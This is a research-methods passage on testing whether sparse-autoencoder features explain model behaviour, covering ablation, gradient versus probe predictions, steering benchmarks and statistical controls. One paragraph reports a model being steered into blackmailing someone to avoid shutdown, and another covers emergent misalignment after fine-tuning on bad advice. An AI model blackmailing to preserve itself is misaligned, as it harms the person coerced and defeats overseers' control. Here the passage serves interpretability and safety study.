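Ablating a feature can also have little or no effect even when the feature did contribute. Later layers sometimes compensate for the missing feature, as in the self-repair experiments, and features can be redundant. Suppose a later unit adds the activations of a crime feature and a sarcasm feature, with its output capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, while removing both takes it to 0. The gradient is also zero here, so single ablations would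 appear to confirm an attribution score of zero for each feature. If the unit multiplied the two activations instead, removing either feature would take the output to 0, and the two ablation effects would add up to twice the output.

Patching requires a second run whose activations differ. The harmful and benign answers share a prompt, so copying a prompt feature from one run to the other changes nothing. Researchers have to patch from a different prompt, from another model, or at a position after the answers diverge. The resets in the introspection experiment were patches between runs with and without an injected concept, so they would have missed a feature that mattered equally in both.

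Group ablation measures the combined effect of a shortlist of features, which researchers then compare with a total. The log ratio between two sampled answers is a poor total because it depends heavily on their lengths. A better one is the change in the log ratio from replacing the layer's whole activation with its average. If that replacement lowers the log ratio by 2.0 and ablating the shortlist lowers it by 1.4, the shortlist accounts for 70% of the layer's contribution on that prompt. Ablating everything except the shortlist is a useful second check, though the two shares need not add up to 100% because features interact.

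### Why activation statistics don't determine an intervention's effect

Guo and colleagues proved that the effects of interventions generally can't be predicted from how a feature's activation varies with the output across ordinary prompts, which would take less work than intervening. Their October 2026 study also measures how large the prediction errors are.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are equal on every prompt, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the output equals their shared value. The model might output the first coordinate, the second, or five times the first minus four times the second. All three rules fit the data, but adding one unit to the first coordinate would change the output by 1, 0 or 5, respectively. More prompts of the same kind can't show which rule is right, because the coordinates are equal on those too.

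The quantity the researchers want to predict is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the change an intervention makes to it, and $F$ the model's output. This is gradient attribution averaged over prompts, for any specified intervention. They compare it with the prediction of a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's activation. They prove that the gap between the two predictions is the sum of three terms.

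One term comes from curvature. If the activation is either −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, a line through the data has a slope of 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. Another term arises when the activation is correlated with something the intervention does not change, like the second coordinate above. This problem is extreme for a probe that reads only the last token, because it predicts no effect from ablating a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

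The remaining term matters for ablation because ablation makes a bigger change on prompts where the feature is more active. If the model is also more sensitive to the feature on those prompts, multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity understates the average of their product. In the paper's example, the activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the others, and the output is a quarter of the activation squared. The probe predicts that zeroing the feature lowers the output by 0.5 on average, and the gradient predicts 1. The actual average fall is 0.5, because the output drops from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and stays at 0 on the rest. The gradient therefore overestimates the effect of full ablation in this example, while the probe happens to be right.

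Guo and colleagues compared the predictions in practice on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks were capitals (in two formats), languages, birthplaces, occupations, antonyms, the last letters of words, completing a pattern from examples, working out who receives an object, addition and subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to test them. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

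For ablations of single features, they checked how often each method predicted whether the correct answer would become more or less likely:

| Model | Pairs of feature and task | Gradient correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 97% | 35% |

The percentages exclude ablations that had no effect. The probes did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted little or no change for about a third of the pairs where the gradient predicted a real one. Almost all of these features were inactive at the final token, the only one the probe used. Probes that averaged over all the tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

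The researchers also steered with small steps, a quarter of the normal variation in a feature's score. The gradient predicted the response almost perfectly, while the probe's predictions were typically more than 100 times too large. With steps as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the response correctly in nearly every case. With steps five times that size, its error was more than half the estimate for most pairs, so attribution scores are of little use for predicting the effects of very strong steering.

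The gradient was also better for picking features. The feature with the largest steering response ranked first by gradient in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with one for the probe and three for the statistic originally used to select the features. In every combination tested, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects when ablated together on unseen prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They also had larger effects on average than sets chosen by the original selection statistic in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues had planned the single-feature ablations in advance. They designed the comparison of sets before running it, but after seeing their overall results.

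The study is good evidence that gradient attribution predicts the effects of ablation, but none of its tasks involves harmful completions. Each prompt has one short correct answer, whereas a harmful–benign comparison takes the difference between two long texts and may have a noisier or flatter gradient. Guo and colleagues also state that attribution doesn't show whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, or whether it is the only mechanism behind it.

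### Predicting which features will steer

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour often choose features by their descriptions, but features with similar descriptions can have different effects. In preliminary results published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two transcoder features that are both active on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

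The effective feature had an effect because it connects to later features for naming colours, while the ineffective one connects mostly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. Inhibiting the ineffective feature did change the answer on a prompt about the hex value of green. The same feature can therefore fail an ablation test on one prompt and pass it on another.

Goel and colleagues tested this on ten groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group could change a given answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from their descriptions. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and a random order would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 using only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes barely helped (0.446). Adding the downstream features to the activating texts instead lowered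 the score to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is closer to chance than to perfect.

They applied the same idea to a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model blackmail, and steering with the others did not. This is evidence that the feature can produce blackmail, but it doesn't explain an existing harmful answer, because the unsteered model had refused.

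Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which have a clear effect on what the model writes. They compute a feature's output score by steering strongly with it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much probability the model gives to the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. This takes one forward pass per feature.

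In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Few features had both. A feature active on "primary" had an output score close to zero, and strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature for hair had an output score of 0.81 and, at the right strength, produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the number of related words per steered text from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. Discarding random features made no significant difference.

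The output score can miss features that matter for this report, because a middle-layer feature that makes the model more willing to help with crimes might not promote any particular word on a neutral prompt. Middle layers had low scores of both kinds, and OpenAI's attribution shortlists came from a middle layer.

In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that could make two reasoning models use particular strategies, such as backtracking. They first ranked 65,536 features with a quick calculation of each one's direct contribution to keywords for each strategy, which left a few dozen candidates. They then tested each candidate by steering with it on 50 validation examples, and kept the one that most often made the strategy more explicit. On new mathematics problems, steering with the chosen features succeeded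 76% of the time, compared with 62% for vectors made by contrasting examples of the strategies. On science questions, the figures were 87% and 72%.

Fang and colleagues used SAEs on the models' last layers, where no later layer can alter a feature's direct contribution. These were the best possible conditions for ranking features by direct contribution, which takes little compute. They argue against selecting features by activation because a highly active feature may have little control over the output. Their results support using a score to shortlist features and an intervention to choose among them. They don't compare the direct score with gradient attribution.

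Easily described features aren't necessarily good for steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on how well a language model could predict its features' activity from descriptions, and on how well its features steered. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time.

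They then selected features by how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They report that this improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% compared with selecting features by Arad and colleagues' output score. When SAEs were judged on these selected features, the correlation between steering scores and interpretability disappeared. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so we can't use it to judge how far to trust any one feature's label. But it does suggest that a shortlist of features with clear descriptions may omit some of the most influential ones.

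### Agreement between attribution methods

When several attribution methods rank the same features highly, their agreement does not confirm the ranking. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that methods can agree with one another and still predict the effects of interventions poorly. SHAP is a method from game theory that credits each input with its average contribution across different combinations of the other inputs.

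In one study, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using GPT-2 Small's activations on an SAE with 32,768 features. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to rank the features by how much they mattered to the classifiers. To test the rankings, they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured its logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

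For a small neural-network classifier, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 91% to 97% in Guo and colleagues' study, because the two studies applied attribution to different models. Guo and colleagues took gradients through the language model whose output they measured. Xie and Al-Moubayed explained a separate classifier and intervened on GPT-2, which may not use the features in the same way. Their result is a reason for caution when attributing a probe's decision, but it is weaker evidence about attribution through the language model itself. Still, methods that explain the same function can share its errors, so their agreement can't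 replace an intervention.

In the same study, the researchers also tested edits with a known effect. They either appended an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. SHAP distinguished the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.79 for insertions but 0.52, close to chance, for deletions. GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the model had been using the deleted words. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts. They conclude that a failed ablation doesn't rule out that some feature carries the effect. If a harmful answer came about because many features associated with caution were each slightly weakened, ablating them one at a time would probably reveal little.

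### Steering compared with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested in *AxBench* whether SAE features are a good way to control a model. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered unrelated instructions. A grading model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

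Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. Three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and SAE features scored 0.165. Even difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, did better at 0.239. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected each concept in labelled text gave a slightly lower steering score than the original choice, 0.157, which again shows that a feature can detect a concept well without being good at controlling it.

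Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had chosen its SAE features poorly. They repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features in the reply, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the reply, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

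Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly right compared with AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unfiltered results, though, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31, so the rest must come from other differences between the two experiments. Each benchmark concept belongs to a particular feature, so filtering presumably also removes the concepts that were hardest to steer. Prompting still scores much higher.

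A developer who only wants fewer harmful answers should therefore try prompting and fine-tuning before steering with SAE features. The features' low steering scores don't count against feature attribution as an explanation, because AxBench tests whether a feature can insert a concept into an unrelated answer. A feature that does this badly could still have tipped the model towards a harmful answer that it was already likely to give. Wu and colleagues also note that the features' automatically generated labels may partly explain the low scores.

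### Blocking features during fine-tuning

If certain features cause emergent misalignment, preventing fine-tuning from strengthening them should prevent the misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* tests this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad financial advice. The researchers started with the shortlist of features whose activation had changed most, and kept those that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then found the strongest effect each feature could have with at most 10% incoherent answers, and selected 20.

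They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $z_k$ is a feature's activation in the model under training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. $K^+$ contains the features whose activations rose in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those whose activations fell. The penalty is zero unless a selected feature moves in the direction associated with misalignment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

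Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and to 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of training data. Across six subjects, an intermediate penalty cut misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give bad advice in the subject they were trained on, with a relative drop of about 4%, so the penalty hadn't stopped them from learning. Penalising random features, or those with the largest activation differences, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

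This is a more demanding test than steering. It shows that changes in these features were part of how fine-tuning normally spread the bad behaviour. However, the misalignment gradually returned with more training epochs, even under strong penalties.

Researchers used patching to find out why misalignment returned despite the penalty on features at layer 20. At every token the newly misaligned model generated, they replaced its layer 20 activation with the original model's. This eliminated the misalignment, so the information responsible must already have been present by that layer. Misalignment also returned when they froze all the later layers during training. A new search found other layer 20 features that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment consistently lower.

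Fine-tuning therefore produced misalignment through the 20 features first, but it could also do so through others. The experiment tests how a model becomes misaligned, and doesn't explain why the finished model gives a harmful answer in one sample and a benign one in the next. Developers could apply the same penalty to features ranked by attribution difference to see whether this works better than penalizing the original 20.

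### Controls

A random feature is a fair comparison only if ablating or steering with it changes the model's activation by a similar amount. Unmatched random features are mostly inactive, which weakened the control in Yeo and colleagues' study of refusal. In the SHAP study, among active features alone, scores calculated for each sentence were no better than average scores at predicting which features mattered, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.29 for the linear classifier. Including inactive features made the per-sentence scores seem much better, with correlations of 0.41 and −0.27. Controls should also match the size of the edit, which is the change in activation times the length of the feature's direction.

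The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort the result of an ablation. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compare each ablation with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the error term in place and changing only the feature's contribution.

Researchers need separate prompts for selecting features and testing them, since the highest scores in a large dictionary will be partly due to luck. *BLOCK-EM* reduced misalignment more on the prompts used for selection than on the held-out ones. Researchers also need held-out prompts to test the steering strength. AxBench picks the best strength for each concept using five instructions and reports the score on five others.

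Results at a single steering strength can mislead because the strength may be too low or too high. In AxBench, stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well. In earlier layers, the concept appeared more often up to a point, then less often. Steering with the hair feature had no effect at low strength and made the model repeat the word "hair" at high strength. It is reasonable to test several strengths and compare features at the same loss of quality, such as the 10% limit on incoherent answers in *BLOCK-EM*.

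A model can stay fluent and avoid harm by refusing everything or by answering harmless questions badly, so the evaluation should include refusal rates and some ordinary tasks as well as fluency. For a harmful–benign comparison, the simplest test of capability is whether the model still gives useful answers to prompts that it always answered acceptably before the intervention.

A feature selected using one model's grades has an advantage when the same model grades the test, because the feature may exploit that model's biases. Adding a second grading model guards against this. Fang and colleagues selected features with GPT-4o as the judge, then tested them by majority vote among GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also repeated the analysis without GPT-4o. Agreement between the language-model judges and people was 0.82.

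Testing 100 features at the usual 5% level would produce about five false positives even if none had any effect. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0005. Suppose ablating a feature cuts harmful answers from 20% to 10%. With 200 answers in each condition, the difference is 2.8 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.005, which is above the corrected threshold. With 400 answers in each, the difference is 4 standard errors and the p-value is well below the threshold.

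The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xie and Al-Moubayed use, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. On average, at most about 5% of these should be false. The SHAP study repeated its analysis with ten random draws of 20 features. Some correlations looked significant in single draws, but none remained significant after correction across the whole set.

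### A protocol for one harmful–benign comparison

Suppose a model answers the money prompt harmfully 20% of the time. A developer samples 400 answers and uses half of them to calculate attribution differences. The desperation feature ranks near the top, with a score of 0.9. The developer now needs to test whether this feature's unusually high activation on the prompt makes harmful answers more likely relative to benign ones. They should write down the graders, steering strengths and pass marks before starting the test.

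1. Recalculate the score on the other 200 answers, then shuffle the harmful and benign labels many times to see what scores arise by chance. A score within the shuffled range refutes the claim that the feature distinguishes the two kinds of answer.

2. Set the feature to its average on the prompt tokens, keep the SAE's error term, and recalculate the probabilities of the held-out answers. The average log ratio should fall by about 0.9. No change, or a rise, refutes the claim that the answers depend on this feature alone. A fall of 0.3 supports the direction of the score and refutes its size. If nothing changes, ablate the feature together with others that have similar directions, because a group may have an effect that none of its members has alone.

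3. Ablate 100 random features that are about as active on the prompt and require edits of about the same size. If more than five of them lower the log ratio by as much as the desperation feature did, the effect is not specific to it.

4. Sample 400 new answers with the feature ablated. The first-order prediction is that about 9% will be harmful. A rate still close to 20% refutes the claim about harmful answers in general, even if step 2 succeeded for the particular texts already sampled. So does a fall that comes entirely from incoherent answers, or one that a second grader doesn't find.

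5. Repeat steps 1 and 2 using harmful and benign answers of similar length and format. If the effect disappears, the feature was influencing the style of the answers and the harm came along with it.

6. Find a calmer prompt, such as "I'd like to save some money by next summer", on which the feature is near its average. Patch in its activation from the original prompt. If harmful answers don't become more common, this refutes the broader claim that the feature leads to harm whenever people ask about money. The claim about the original prompt can still be true.

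7. Steer with the feature at five strengths in each direction. Harmful answers should become steadily more common in one direction and rarer in the other. If they increase in both directions, or only once the text stops making sense, this refutes the claim that the feature can control the behaviour. A success here adds nothing to the evidence from steps 2 to 4 about what caused the original answers.

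8. Ablate the whole shortlist at once on the held-out answers, then replace the layer's entire activation on the prompt with its average. If the shortlist lowers the log ratio by 0.4 and the full replacement lowers it by 2.0, the shortlist accounts for only a fifth of this layer's contribution. That would refute any claim that the shortlist explains the model's preference, even if every feature on it had passed the earlier steps.
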